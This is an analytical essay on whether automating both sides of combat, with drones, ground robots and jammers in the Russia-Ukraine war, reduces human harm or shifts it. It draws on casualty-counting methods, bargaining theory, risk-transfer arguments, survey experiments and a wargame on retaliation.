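# Does Automating Both Sides of Combat Reduce Human Harm or Move It?

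## What the question asks and how harm is counted

Two-sided automation means both sides in a war use uncrewed machines for a large share of their scouting, striking, supply and defence. Russia and Ukraine have taken it furthest. By mid-2025 each was launching more than a million small drones a year, according to Meduza's *How drones change everything, and nothing*, and each also used jammers and other weapons to stop the enemy's drones. Machines now often destroy other machines, and some people hope the trend will end with machines doing the fighting while people stay out of range.

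Mykhailo Fedorov held that hope as Ukraine's defence minister. He predicted to Kramer, in the New York Times profile *Enter the killer robots* (spring 2026), that robotic systems would do all of the fighting and that the most dangerous ground along the front would empty of people. He also told Kramer that his nearer aim was to raise Russian casualties from about 35,000 killed and wounded a month to more than 50,000. After leaving office, he said that robots and drones should fight wherever possible, because "that is how we preserve the lives of our soldiers" (*Robotics will inevitably reshape warfare, Fedorov says*, The New Voice of Ukraine). "Our soldiers" covers only Ukraine's side, and an army can spare its own soldiers with machines that kill more of the enemy's.

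One answer is that harm falls because robots are destroyed instead of soldiers being killed. The other is that harm moves from one army to the other, from soldiers to civilians, or from people under fire to people who lose electricity and medical care. Researchers at the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, argued for the second in Just Security's *Drones are Changing How Wars Harm Civilians* (2025). They cited, among other evidence, a rise in recorded drone incidents affecting health care or aid deliveries worldwide, from fewer than 10 a year before 2022 to 308 in 2024. Both answers can be true at once. Zander (2026), in *How drones and ground robots are reshaping war in Ukraine*, reported from near Kupiansk that the machines help soldiers survive but are also becoming one of the deadliest dangers they face.

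Most of the evidence comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine, with comparisons from Sudan, Myanmar, Nagorno-Karabakh, and the fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran.

### The machines

A short-range drone is a small aircraft flown within tens of kilometres of the front. The most common kind has a camera that gives the pilot a first-person view (FPV), and the pilot flies it into the target. Others hover and drop grenades or mines. In its bulletin *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) reported that these drones have a range of about 30 kilometres from the operator, a battery life of about an hour and a top speed above 100 kilometres an hour. Builders can assemble one from commercial parts for a few hundred dollars.

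A long-range attack drone, such as the Shahed type, carries a much larger charge for hundreds of kilometres and explodes at the end of its only flight. UN reports usually call it a loitering munition. Newer mid-range drones fall between these two classes and hit roads, depots and vehicles well behind the front.

An interceptor drone destroys other drones in the air. The Kyiv Independent quoted one assessment that most Ukrainian interceptors still lacked AI. The Strategist described faster interceptors, built to catch jet-powered drones, that use software to steer the final approach.

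Ground robots are uncrewed vehicles, mostly on wheels or tracks. Wheels and tracks keep them cheap and easy to repair, as RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explained, but also keep them off much of the ground that infantry can climb, jump or wade across. They regularly bring out the wounded, carry supplies and clear mines, and they increasingly fight, according to a CNN report published by KRDO.

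Jammers drown out a drone's radio or satellite-navigation signal with a stronger one. A small handheld jammer can stop the simplest drones. In spoofing, the defender sends false navigation signals so that the drone misjudges where it is. A fibre-optic drone avoids radio jamming because its pilot controls it over a thin cable that it unwinds in flight.

Together these weapons have produced the kill zone, the belt on both sides of the front where drones can find and strike almost anything that moves. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, put it at roughly 20 to 40 kilometres.

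### How much a person still decides

People still take part in most of what is called "machines fighting machines." With an ordinary FPV drone, a pilot chooses the target and steers all the way to it. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks an object on the screen, perhaps a bunker or a soldier, and software steers the drone toward it even if the radio link fails. Trench Art dated the large-scale use of this software to 2025 for short-range drones and to 2026 for mid-range ones. A basic long-range drone has no pilot during the flight, but a person enters its destination before launch.

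The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Swissinfo's *Warfare rewired*, describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". A drone that flies itself for hours doesn't meet that definition if a person selects its targets. The Hornet, a Ukrainian-American drone with a range of up to 150 kilometres, is harder to classify. Its software identifies targets in live video, tells decoys from real vehicles and steers the final dive. It acts as an autonomous weapon on flights where no person approves the target that the software has found.

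A person still takes part in most strikes. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI handled separate functions, such as recognising or tracking a target, but that systems typically did not find, select and engage targets on their own. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy". Another developer said in the same article that both sides already had fuller autonomy but did not use it widely.

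That boundary is shifting. In August, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a disputed report that fully autonomous drones had gone into combat in Ukraine. On 2 December, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026) wrote in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. Ground robots are further behind. Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) described a Ukrainian test of AI navigation, reported on 2 December, as the world's first AI-controlled mission by a ground robot.

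### Who can be harmed

The hopeful account is about front-line soldiers. Each army's soldiers have to be counted separately because the same belt of drones protects some and exposes others. CSIS reported that Russia sends small squads into the kill zone on foot, while Ukraine typically does not send infantry in on foot.

Behind them are drone crews and supply troops. A pilot working from a cellar some kilometres back is safer than a rifleman in a trench, but pilots have become targets themselves. CSIS reports that Russia's Rubikon centre, which specialises in drone warfare, has been effective at striking Ukrainian drone operators and cutting supply lines. Drivers face ambushes on roads ten kilometres or more behind the front, and soldiers on both sides often have to walk the last several kilometres to their positions.

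Civilians near the front live within reach of short-range drones. HRMMU found that this reach grew from about 10 to about 30 kilometres from the front line in roughly a year, which put more towns in danger. Many of those who stay are old, poor or unable to move easily. Civilians in distant cities face missiles and long-range drones instead, so a change at the front may not make them any safer. Both groups include people in Russia and in occupied territory.

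The last group consists of people hurt later or indirectly. The UN Human Rights Office's *UN report details increase in civilian deaths* (2026) states that Russian strikes on power and heating plants during the winter of 2025–2026 interrupted heating for hundreds of thousands of people in extreme cold and cut electricity to hospitals. Near the front, drone attacks on ambulances kept medical staff from reaching patients. Unexploded munitions and mines harm people even when the shooting stops. *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026) notes that during a local ceasefire around Oleshky, in Kherson region, the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine recorded no civilian casualties from attacks in the region but still recorded casualties from mines.

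### Adding up the harm

A simple identity keeps these groups in view:

Total harm = the sum, over all groups, of (people exposed × rate of harm × duration)

Total harm is H = Σ N × r × T, summed over every group exposed. For each group, N is the number of people exposed, r is the number of casualties per exposed person per month, and T is the number of months the exposure lasts. The formula is true by definition and predicts nothing, but it makes it easy to see which factors a claim about saved lives has left out.

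In an invented example, an army holds a stretch of front with 1,000 soldiers in trenches and 1,000 supply troops behind them. The army replaces its losses, so the number exposed in each group stays constant. It then brings in drones and pulls half the soldiers out of the trenches. The enemy brings in drones too, and the supply roads become three times as dangerous.

| Group | People exposed | Casualties per 100 people per month | Casualties in 12 months |
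|---|---|---|---|
| Trench soldiers, before | 1,000 | 5 | 600 |
| Supply troops, before | 1,000 | 1 | 120 |
| Trench soldiers, after | 500 | 5 | 300 |
| Supply troops, after | 1,000 | 3 | 360 |

Casualties in the trenches fall by half, but the total falls only from 720 to 660. If the war then lasts 14 months instead of 12, the total rises to 770, more than the army would have lost without the drones. The table does not include civilians or the other army.

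Each step in the example has some counterpart in Ukraine. Fewer soldiers hold the front line than in 2022, but those who enter the kill zone face extremely high casualty rates, so exposure can fall while the casualty rate rises. Meduza argued that drones help both armies conserve manpower while making breakthroughs harder, and that they could prolong the war by years. Nobody can check that forecast yet, but it concerns the war's duration, which a monthly casualty rate doesn't measure.

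The identity counts a broken arm the same as a death, and harm to a soldier the same as harm to a child. Two wars with the same total can therefore differ greatly in who suffered and how badly, which is a reason to look at the separate terms as well as the sum.

### The missing comparison

Anyone who says that drones have reduced harm is comparing the war as it happened with the same war fought without drones. Nobody can observe that second war, and public claims often ignore this problem. In a speech covered in 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots*, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said that ground robots had carried out 22,000 missions in three months and that lives "were saved more than 22,000 times". This is literally true only if a soldier would otherwise have died on every mission. If soldiers would have made half the trips, and one trip in fifty would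 have killed one soldier, the robots saved 220 lives. Those two proportions are invented, but estimating the lives saved requires proportions like them, and they can't be calculated from the number of missions.

The same gap weakens arguments on the other side. CSIS cited estimates that drones cause over 90 percent of Russian casualties, but this does not mean that Russia would have had 90 percent fewer casualties without them. Both armies now rely less on artillery, and without drones, shells would have hit some of the same people.

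Comparing early and late periods of one war helps only a little, because so much else changes. CSIS attributed Russia's losses to its strategy of attrition, poor tactics and training, corruption and low morale, as well as to Ukrainian defences. It added that Russia's loss of access to the Starlink satellite network in early 2026 probably made matters worse. If casualties rise as drone use rises, the increase could therefore have several causes. Other wars and experiments can provide some of the missing evidence, but other wars involve different armies, and volunteers in experiments are not in danger.

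### Counts, estimates and claims

The figures for the war as it happened are uneven too. Jewell, Spagat and Jewell, in *Accounting for Civilian Casualties*, distinguish documenting deaths, or listing them with details about each, from estimating them, usually by extrapolating from observed deaths. UN figures for civilians in Ukraine come from documentation. The *Guidance on Casualty Recording* (2019) from OHCHR, the UN human rights office, requires staff to examine every allegation within the scope of the system and check it against a range of sources. In Ukraine, a finding must meet the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which OHCHR's *Situation of human rights in Ukraine* (2026) explains as what an ordinarily prudent observer would conclude from verified information.

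This method gives a minimum, which is why UN figures come with the words "at least". How complete that minimum is varies by place. Russia has not given monitors access to occupied territory, and HRMMU has been unable to verify the vast majority of Russian allegations about civilians killed there and in Russia. A low verified figure for those places may mean that there were few casualties, or that there were few witnesses to confirm them. Counts can also omit indirect deaths, such as that of a patient who dies because no ambulance could come. The UN mission in Libya, for example, explicitly excluded indirect deaths from its civilian figures.

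Military casualty figures are mostly estimates or claims. Neither Moscow nor Kyiv gives timely data on its own losses, according to Associated Press reporting cited in Fox News' *US, Russia and Ukraine to hold first trilateral talks since 2022*. Each has reasons to understate its own deaths and exaggerate the enemy's. Jewell and colleagues note that American forces in Vietnam, where counting enemy casualties was central to the strategy, often grossly overcounted them. Zelenskyy's figure for Russian soldiers killed, relayed in the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 1, 2026* (2026), is at least 50% higher than the CSIS estimate.

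Differing definitions widen the range of casualty estimates. "Casualties" normally means killed and wounded, though readers often mistake it for deaths. CSIS also counts the missing, some of whom may be prisoners or deserters. Russia Matters' *The Russia-Ukraine War Report Card, July 8, 2026* (2026) counts only killed and wounded, citing one unnamed former Western official, and its figure for Ukraine is about half that of CSIS. The missing are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

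These differences make it risky to count soldiers and civilians in one total. The CSIS range for Ukrainian military deaths is 25,000 wide, more than all the civilian deaths the UN had recorded in Ukraine by mid-2026, so a combined total might not show it if civilian deaths doubled.

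## Theory: why machine losses might spare people, and why they might not

### The case for less harm

The hopeful argument starts with substitution. If the enemy hits a robot on a dangerous trip, the army loses a machine instead of a soldier. In *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, the roboticists Arkin and Sukhatme (2015) described several ways this could work. One soldier with machines can do the work of several, so the army sends fewer people. Those it does send can see and shoot from further away. Driverless convoys and cargo drones can supply remote outposts. Their firmest example is bomb disposal, in which a technician steers a robot to the device from a distance. They reported wide agreement that such robots had saved many lives.

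Bomb disposal is also an unusually favourable case, because a planted bomb can't choose another target when a robot approaches, the way an enemy army can. Arkin and Sukhatme listed a potential reduction in friendly casualties as the benefit and left the protection of civilians as an open question.

A second argument concerns precision. The legal scholar Kenneth Anderson, in a passage quoted by the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, called drones "a step forward in humanitarian technology". Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, noted that a drone can watch a possible target for hours before anyone fires. It also carries an accurate weapon. That should help an operator tell a fighter from a farmer, but it helps only if the operator wants to spare the farmer and the army doesn't respond to better accuracy by striking far more often. Suppose an army carries out ten strikes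 and kills one civilian for every two strikes, so five civilians die. If better accuracy lowers the rate to one civilian for every ten strikes, but the army carries out a hundred strikes, ten civilians die even though each strike is five times safer.

The third argument is that machines have no emotions. Arkin made it at length in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure, and it doesn't shoot out of panic or to avenge a friend. This applies to a weapon whose software decides when to fire, but only partly to an FPV drone, because the pilot, though further from danger, can still want revenge. The argument also depends on the software's developers wanting a restrained weapon and being able to build one that recognises a surrendering soldier.

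In all three arguments, automation lowers the number of people exposed or the rate at which they are hurt. Total harm falls only if other changes don't cancel that gain. The enemy could find new ways to hit the people who remain, or attack other people instead. The war could also last much longer, or there could be many more wars.

### Cheaper war

If automation reduces what governments lose in war, they may be more willing to fight. Researchers usually analyse this with a model from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides fight when war destroys things they both value and both would do better to agree in advance on the result that fighting would produce.

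In his model, states A and B divide something worth 1 in total, such as a disputed territory. A gets a share x and B gets the rest. If they fight, A wins everything with probability p, and the war costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, measured in the same units as the territory. If neither state likes or dislikes gambling, war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than p − c_A. B prefers any deal that leaves A with less than p + c_B. The deals that both prefer to war lie between those two points:

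Width of the bargaining range = (p + c_B) − (p − c_A) = c_A + c_B

The width of the range is the sum of the two sides' costs. If the sides are evenly matched (p = 0.5) and automation cuts each side's cost from 0.2 to 0.05, the range shrinks to a quarter of its former width.

| Cost of war to each side | Smallest share A will accept | Largest share B will concede | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
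| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

A narrower range doesn't start a war by itself. If both states know the odds and each other's costs, A demands slightly less than the most B would concede, and B accepts. This works whether the range is 0.1 or 0.4. Lower costs of war become dangerous when something else hinders bargaining. In Fearon's account, this happens mainly when states hide information from each other or can't trust each other to keep a deal.

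Hidden information can prevent a settlement when war costs less. If each side privately believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning and war costs each side 0.2, A insists on at least 0.4 and B will concede up to 0.6, so they can still settle. If war costs each side 0.05, A insists on at least 0.55 and B will concede at most 0.45, so they can't. Fearon pointed out that rational leaders should realise that both estimates can't be right, and could in principle compare what they know. They often don't, because a state gains by exaggerating its strength and loses by revealing its plans. New weapons could make such disagreements more common, since each army knows much more about its own software and tactics than about the enemy's.

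The states may also agree on the odds but not know each other's costs. In Fearon's version of this problem, A makes one demand without knowing B's cost of fighting, and B accepts or goes to war. A larger demand brings A more if B accepts, but carries a greater risk of war. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.4, and A's cost is 0.2. A's best demand then carries a 25 percent risk of war. If automation cuts only A's cost, to 0.05, the risk rises to about 44 percent, because A has less to fear from a refusal. If B automates too, and its possible costs shrink by the same proportion, to between 0 and 0.1, the risk returns to 25 percent.

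These invented numbers show why it matters whether one side automates or both do. One-sided automation makes the better-equipped state bolder. If both sides automate, the effect can cancel out, provided uncertainty about costs shrinks along with the costs.

The other difficulty is that states may not trust each other to keep a deal. If attacking first raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, no peaceful deal is stable, because each side does better by breaking it. A first-strike advantage of 0.2 leaves room for a stable deal when the costs add up to 0.4, but not when they add up to 0.1. Lower costs also strengthen the case for attacking a rival before it grows stronger. Fearon showed that a declining state prefers to fight now when its expected loss of power is large relative to its cost of war. A state that saw its neighbour building a much larger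 robot army could reason this way.

Lin-Greenberg (2019), in *Remote Controlled Restraint*, noted that many scholars and policymakers share the fear that force will be used more often, and researchers have since tested this in wargames and surveys. One weakness of the argument is that the model includes only the costs that decide a government's choice. Fearon acknowledged that leaders can enjoy a war's benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer its costs, but he set that case aside. A leader who cares little about soldiers' lives won't become much more willing to use force when robots save them, and harm to civilians won't restrain a leader who ignores it.

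### Why losing machines may not compel anyone

For a war to end, one side has to give in or lose the ability to fight. The political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) doubted in *Blood and robots* that destroying machines would usually bring this about. He distinguished conquering, which means taking something by force, from compelling, which means hurting or threatening an opponent until it hands the thing over. A mugger who demands a wallet is compelling the victim, while one who knocks the victim out and takes it is conquering. Compelling works only if the loser is suffering enough to consent.

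Gartzke then imagined two countries with robot armies, one of which destroys the other's. If the stakes are small, the loser may make a modest concession and the war ends with few people hurt. If the stakes are large, the loser can refuse to concede. It bought the robots because losing them hurt less than losing soldiers, so their destruction puts limited pressure on it, and it can build more, perhaps better ones. The winner must offer generous terms or find something that hurts the loser more. It could bomb the robot factories, but the loser could still refuse to surrender. The next step is to attack people, few of whom are on the battlefield.

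A side that is losing a contest in which both sides attack only machines also has a reason to change targets, because it may do better by attacking something else. The proposal to allow machines to attack only other machines would therefore be hardest to uphold when one side was losing.

Gartzke also expected machine wars to last longer. By fighting, governments learn how strong the other side is and how much it is willing to suffer. A battle between robots shows each side's strength but reveals little about its willingness to suffer, because neither government has risked what it values most. Each can therefore go on believing that the other will soon give up.

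Gartzke's historical evidence comes from bombing. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War hoping that bombers would spare them the casualties of trench warfare. When crews couldn't hit factories accurately, the Allies turned to bombing cities. In 1991 air attacks wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces without persuading him to leave Kuwait. Japan's leaders kept preparing to resist as American bombing destroyed their industry, and Gartzke argued that only the atomic bombs changed their plans.

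Scholars have long disputed whether killing civilians compels governments to make concessions. Thomas Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966) treated the power to hurt as a kind of bargaining power, separate from the power to defeat an army. In a strategy of punishment, an attacker threatens more pain and offers to stop in return for a concession. Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win* (1996) compared punishment with denial, which means showing an opponent that its military plan can't work. Pape found that punishing civilians from the air rarely won important concessions and that denial did better. He also read the Japanese case differently from Gartzke, arguing that Japan surrendered because its leaders came to see that they couldn't defend the home islands, and that the suffering of its cities was not decisive.

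If Pape is right, destroying machines can sometimes end a war. An army that depends on drones to hold its trenches and on robots to supply them may lose the ground when it loses the machines, and its government then faces defeat even if few soldiers have died. Only losses that stop the army from carrying out its plan have this effect, so destroying drones that factories replace within a week does not. But a government can still attack cities because it believes punishment will work, even if the record suggests that it won't, and that belief is enough for Gartzke's prediction about targets to hold.

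Gartzke wrote before the full-scale war in Ukraine, which differs from the war he imagined because large numbers of soldiers remain within reach of enemy drones. Both sides therefore still have soldiers to kill. He also allowed that robot wars in unpopulated places could dramatically reduce deaths. His argument is strongest for more complete automation than either army has reached, and for disputes in which neither government will accept a small loss.

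### Moving the risk

The sociologist Martin Shaw described another way that protecting soldiers can harm civilians, even when nobody wants to hurt them. *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* (Shaw, 2004) examined four wars in which Western armies lost very few soldiers. They fought from high-flying aircraft and heavily armoured vehicles, and left much of the ground fighting to local allies. Shaw called this risk-transfer war, in which commanders protect their own troops by methods that endanger other people. He regarded repeated small massacres of civilians as an expected part of the method, though each was an accident in the sense that nobody had specifically intended it.

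He collected estimates of who died, many of them very rough.

| War | Western soldiers killed by the enemy | Enemy soldiers killed | Civilians killed directly by Western forces | Civilians who died indirectly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 20,000–56,000 | 3,500 | 60,000–111,000 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | Probably few |
| Afghanistan, 2001–2003 | 60 | Thousands or tens of thousands | 1,000–10,000 | 3,200 by January 2002 |
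| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 9,200 | 3,750–9,900 | Thousands |

The largest civilian figure is the estimate of indirect deaths in 1991 from the health effects of wrecked infrastructure. E-International Relations' *The Legitimacy of War Today* gives a similar total, perhaps a hundred thousand or more, but includes people killed when Iraq's government crushed the postwar revolts. Either way, a count of civilians killed by bombs would have missed most of the deaths.

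The table shows how unequal the deaths were, but not how much risk anyone transferred. Measuring that would require knowing how many civilians would have died if Western forces had taken more risks, for example by flying lower or sending in infantry. A ground assault on a city can also kill many civilians. Shaw acknowledged that direct civilian deaths were very low compared with Korea and Vietnam, and that the main risk had moved back from enemy civilians to enemy soldiers. His strongest point is that when commanders could protect a pilot or a civilian but not both, they tended to protect the pilot.

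Legal and ethical writers have asked whether that choice is acceptable. In *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare*, the legal scholar Paul Kahn (2002) argued that the moral permission to kill in war depends on both sides being at risk. He concluded that without this shared risk war must become policing, with different rules for using force and different institutions to control the decision. For example, a soldier may ordinarily shoot a sleeping enemy soldier, but a police officer may not shoot a sleeping suspect. Kahn's argument suggests that the stricter standard should apply when an army's machines face human soldiers who can't threaten anyone on the other side. In *Unsatisfying Wars*, Blum and Luban (2014) raised a related objection to fighting on until one's own risk is close to zero, because the extra safety comes from putting risk on other people.

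Shaw and Kahn both had one-sided wars in mind. When both armies have drones, each can strike the other's pilots and supply troops, so soldiers' risk remains mutual. But either army, not only a stronger one, can still transfer risk to the civilians around it. A crew that moves from an open field into a village cellar becomes safer and makes the village a target. Shaw's argument can at least be compared with casualty records, but Kahn's is about what is permissible, so it can't be used to predict how many people will die.

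### Fewer deaths in each war, but more wars

In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argued that going to war is politically easier for a government when fewer of its own soldiers die. A strong state can then invade a weak one with less opposition at home, and two strong states can more easily begin a small clash, which may grow. To show that their worry didn't depend on inaccurate weapons, they assumed that autonomous weapons would comply with basic military ethics and cause no more civilian casualties than conventional war, though they considered this too optimistic.

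Better weapons make this problem worse, because a more capable machine replaces more soldiers. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also expected weaker opponents to turn to terrorism, assassination and attacks on civilians, because they could no longer hurt the stronger side by killing its soldiers in battle. Gartzke made the same prediction for one-sided robot war. Having fewer people on the battlefield would also mean fewer witnesses, making it easier for governments to hide war crimes.

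The more automation reduces deaths per war, the more the number of wars must increase before total deaths rise. If automation halves deaths per war, the number of wars must more than double. If it cuts them by 90 percent, the number must increase more than tenfold. Simmons-Edler and colleagues gave reasons to expect more wars but did not estimate how many more, so their argument establishes a danger without showing that total deaths would rise.

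As one remedy, they recommended that armies keep a significant number of people on the battlefield alongside the machines, partly because the risk to those people discourages governments from fighting. This would give up some of the safety that attracts armies to robots. The trade is reasonable only if the presence of soldiers prevents enough wars, and nobody has measured that.

### When a smaller army suffers more casualties

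The same trade-off can arise within a single war. Suppose each side replaces its losses to keep 10,000 soldiers exposed, and 5 percent of them are killed or wounded each month. In a 12-month war, each side suffers 6,000 casualties. If both sides instead automate, each exposes only 2,000 soldiers, but the enemy's drones triple the monthly casualty rate to 15 percent and the war lasts 24 months. Each side then suffers 7,200 casualties.

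| Case | Soldiers exposed | Monthly rate | Months | Casualties per side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without automation | 10,000 | 5% | 12 | 6,000 |
| Fewer soldiers exposed, nothing else changed | 2,000 | 5% | 12 | 1,200 |
| Rate also triples | 2,000 | 15% | 12 | 3,600 |
| War also doubles, but the rate doesn't change | 2,000 | 5% | 24 | 2,400 |
| Rate triples and war doubles | 2,000 | 15% | 24 | 7,200 |

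The result depends on how long the war lasts. Even with the tripled rate, automation cuts each side's losses from 500 a month to 300, so its total stays below the 6,000 lost without automation until the war reaches 20 months, and exceeds it after that. The higher rate also matters, because doubling the war's length would not by itself push the total past 6,000. In a 24-month war, the two totals would be equal if the monthly rate were 12.5 percent.

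The soldiers who remain exposed are in much more danger. Each exposed position produces 3.6 casualties over the longer war, compared with 0.6 over the shorter one.

More civilians are hurt in the longer war even if targeting does not change. If 50 are hurt each month, a 12-month war hurts 600 and a 24-month war hurts 1,200. But the doubled duration is an assumption, and there are reasons to think automation could shorten or prevent wars.

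### Would the machines run out, and does defence gain?

The first reason machine losses might spare people is that they could exhaust a side's means of fighting. Richard Cobden, a nineteenth-century British politician quoted by Gartzke, expected a war between two great industrial nations to use up material so fast that it would soon bring "the combatants to reason". In the modern version of this argument, a side that has lost all its robots must stop fighting. If that happened before many people died, automation would have shortened the war and spared lives.

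Machine losses can exhaust an army only while it loses machines faster than it can build or buy them. Small drones are unlikely to run out, given how many Russia and Ukraine already launch each year. Expensive machines, scarce components and trained pilots may run out sooner. Gartzke's answer to Cobden was that the loser can use any pause to rearm, so the winner has a reason to attack factories. Exhaustion could shorten a war and still harm the people who work in those factories or depend on the same power stations.

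The second reason is that automation may favour defence. In Fearon's model, a state has less reason to break the peace if it does better defending than attacking. Suppose automation cuts each side's cost of fighting to 0.05, but A's chance of winning is 0.4 if it attacks and 0.6 if B attacks. Any deal that gives A a share between 0.35 and 0.65 is then stable. That range is 0.3 wide, three times what the lower costs alone would allow. If drones make it very hard to cross open ground, governments may decide that invasion isn't worth trying.

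But strong defence can prolong a war once it has started, as Meduza warned about Ukraine. It could also make starting one seem less frightening. Fearon noted that weapons which make total defeat more likely can discourage war, because states care about survival. By the same reasoning, weapons that produce stalemates could weaken that deterrent. Better defence may bring fewer but longer wars, and the theory doesn't settle which effect is larger.

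### Predictions that separate the theories

Several of these mechanisms can operate at once, but they don't all predict the same pattern.

| Mechanism | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots replace soldiers | Casualties on both sides fall where robots take over dangerous jobs and the fighting is equally intense | Casualties stay level or rise although fewer soldiers are exposed |
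| Precision spares civilians | Fewer civilians are hurt in places where drones replace artillery | Civilian casualties rise there, even after allowing for heavier fighting |
| Cheaper war | States with uncrewed forces use force more often, especially against states without them | They use force no more often than similar states |
| Machine losses don't compel | Attackers shift toward cities and industry as enemy soldiers become harder to reach | Attacks on cities grow just as fast while soldiers are still within reach |
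| Risk transfer | A tactic that protects soldiers raises civilian casualties in the same area | The tactic lowers both |
| Exhaustion | One side's supply of machines falls before it stops fighting | Production keeps up with losses as the war continues |
| Defence gains more | Fewer invasions, slower front lines and longer wars | Armies with drones break through and win quickly |

Testing some of these predictions requires careful comparisons. A country that builds ten times as many long-range drones will probably hit more cities, whatever its reasons. A rising number of strikes is therefore consistent with Gartzke's theory, but also with the simpler explanation that the weapons became cheap. The share of strikes aimed at cities and industry is more informative, as is the timing of changes in that share. Gartzke's theory predicts that the share will rise when there are few soldiers to target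 or when battles between machines stop producing results.

Risk transfer and substitution are easier to tell apart, because they imply different outcomes for civilians when soldiers become safer. Testing them requires evidence on military and civilian casualties from the same places and months, since a fall in military casualties in one region and a rise in civilian casualties in another could have unrelated causes.

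The war in Ukraine can't show by itself whether drones make governments more willing to go to war. Russia began its full-scale invasion before either side used drones on anything near today's scale, so their later spread can't explain that decision. Testing the claim requires studying many disputes, including those in which governments had drones and chose not to fight.

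## Wargames and surveys: how people decide when machines are lost instead of soldiers

Governments rarely publish how they decided whether to strike, and researchers cannot rerun a real crisis with a crewed aircraft in place of a drone. Researchers have therefore written fictional crises and asked people to respond to them. Every participant reads the same story, except that some versions involve a drone and others involve soldiers or a crewed aircraft. When researchers assign the versions at random, that change is the most likely cause of any consistent difference in the answers.

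One theory predicts that people will use force more readily when only machines are at risk. The experiments test this, and also whether people retaliate less when an enemy destroys only a machine, which would make a small clash less likely to grow.

### Support for using force

In June 2014, as the United States debated how to fight the Islamic State group, 56 percent of Americans in a CBS and New York Times poll favoured drone strikes and 43 percent favoured strikes by crewed aircraft. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, cited this gap but noted that polls can't explain it. People might prefer drones because pilots stay safe, because they think drones are more accurate, or for some other reason.

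Walsh and Schulzke ran a series of survey experiments. In most of them, respondents read a mock news story about a planned American attack by drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops. For two experiments, the polling company YouGov supplied respondents matched to the American population. The rest used workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, who tend to be younger and more liberal than that population. Respondents supported drone attacks most and ground attacks least. One experiment varied many features of the attack at once to compare their effects. Using drones had a moderate effect on support, about as large as that of the mission's chance of success or the respondent's gender.

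Walsh and Schulzke also looked for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else bears the consequences. When an attack was risky and a peaceful alternative existed, respondents preferred the alternative, whatever the weapon. They concluded that drones could tip a closely divided public towards war, but that the added support was probably too small to change the number of wars much.

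Two years later, McDonald and Walsh (2020) questioned even the moderate effect in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*. They argued that the choice of weapon also gives respondents information about the mission. Someone who reads that the government is sending drones may guess that the mission would be unusually dangerous for troops. In three new experiments, they told respondents that the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or ground troops, and support for the two then didn't differ. The earlier preference for drones may therefore have come partly from guesses about the mission. Real voters make such guesses too, so the earlier experiments may still describe how people react to a government's announcement, even if they don't isolate the value people place on soldiers' safety.

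*Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (RAND, 2026), a dissertation submitted in 2023, includes a survey in which robotic weapons had no significant effect on Russian public support for a proposed military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence. The dissertation also contains a mathematical model in which autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost or raising the political benefits of fighting. The survey and the model can both be right, because a government may find war more attractive even if its public doesn't.

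There is less evidence on leaders. Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022) cites earlier studies in which American presidents and national security officials were more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. But a leader who readily deploys drones may still refuse to start a war, which is a much bigger decision.

### When the enemy shoots something down

The main evidence on retaliation is a wargame that Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, ran with 28 people who had military experience. He randomly divided them into seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as an American military planning cell and had 30 minutes to advise a senior commander on how to respond.

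In the scenario, the United States is supporting an ally, Dakastan, in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brings down an American reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The scenario differed between teams only in the type of aircraft and whether anyone died. Four teams were told they had lost an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three were told they had lost an MC-12, a crewed aircraft that does a similar job, and all four of its crew.

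| Recommendation | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Military strikes on Katunia | 0 | 3 |
| Military recovery operation in Katunia | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |

The teams that had lost a drone chose diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, higher alert levels, fighter escorts and shows of force. One participant summed up a team's view as "We are not going to war over a Predator". Another joked about sending Katunia a bill. Among the teams that had lost a crew, an Army colonel said, "The gloves are off," and participants talked about the dead and the duty to bring their bodies home.

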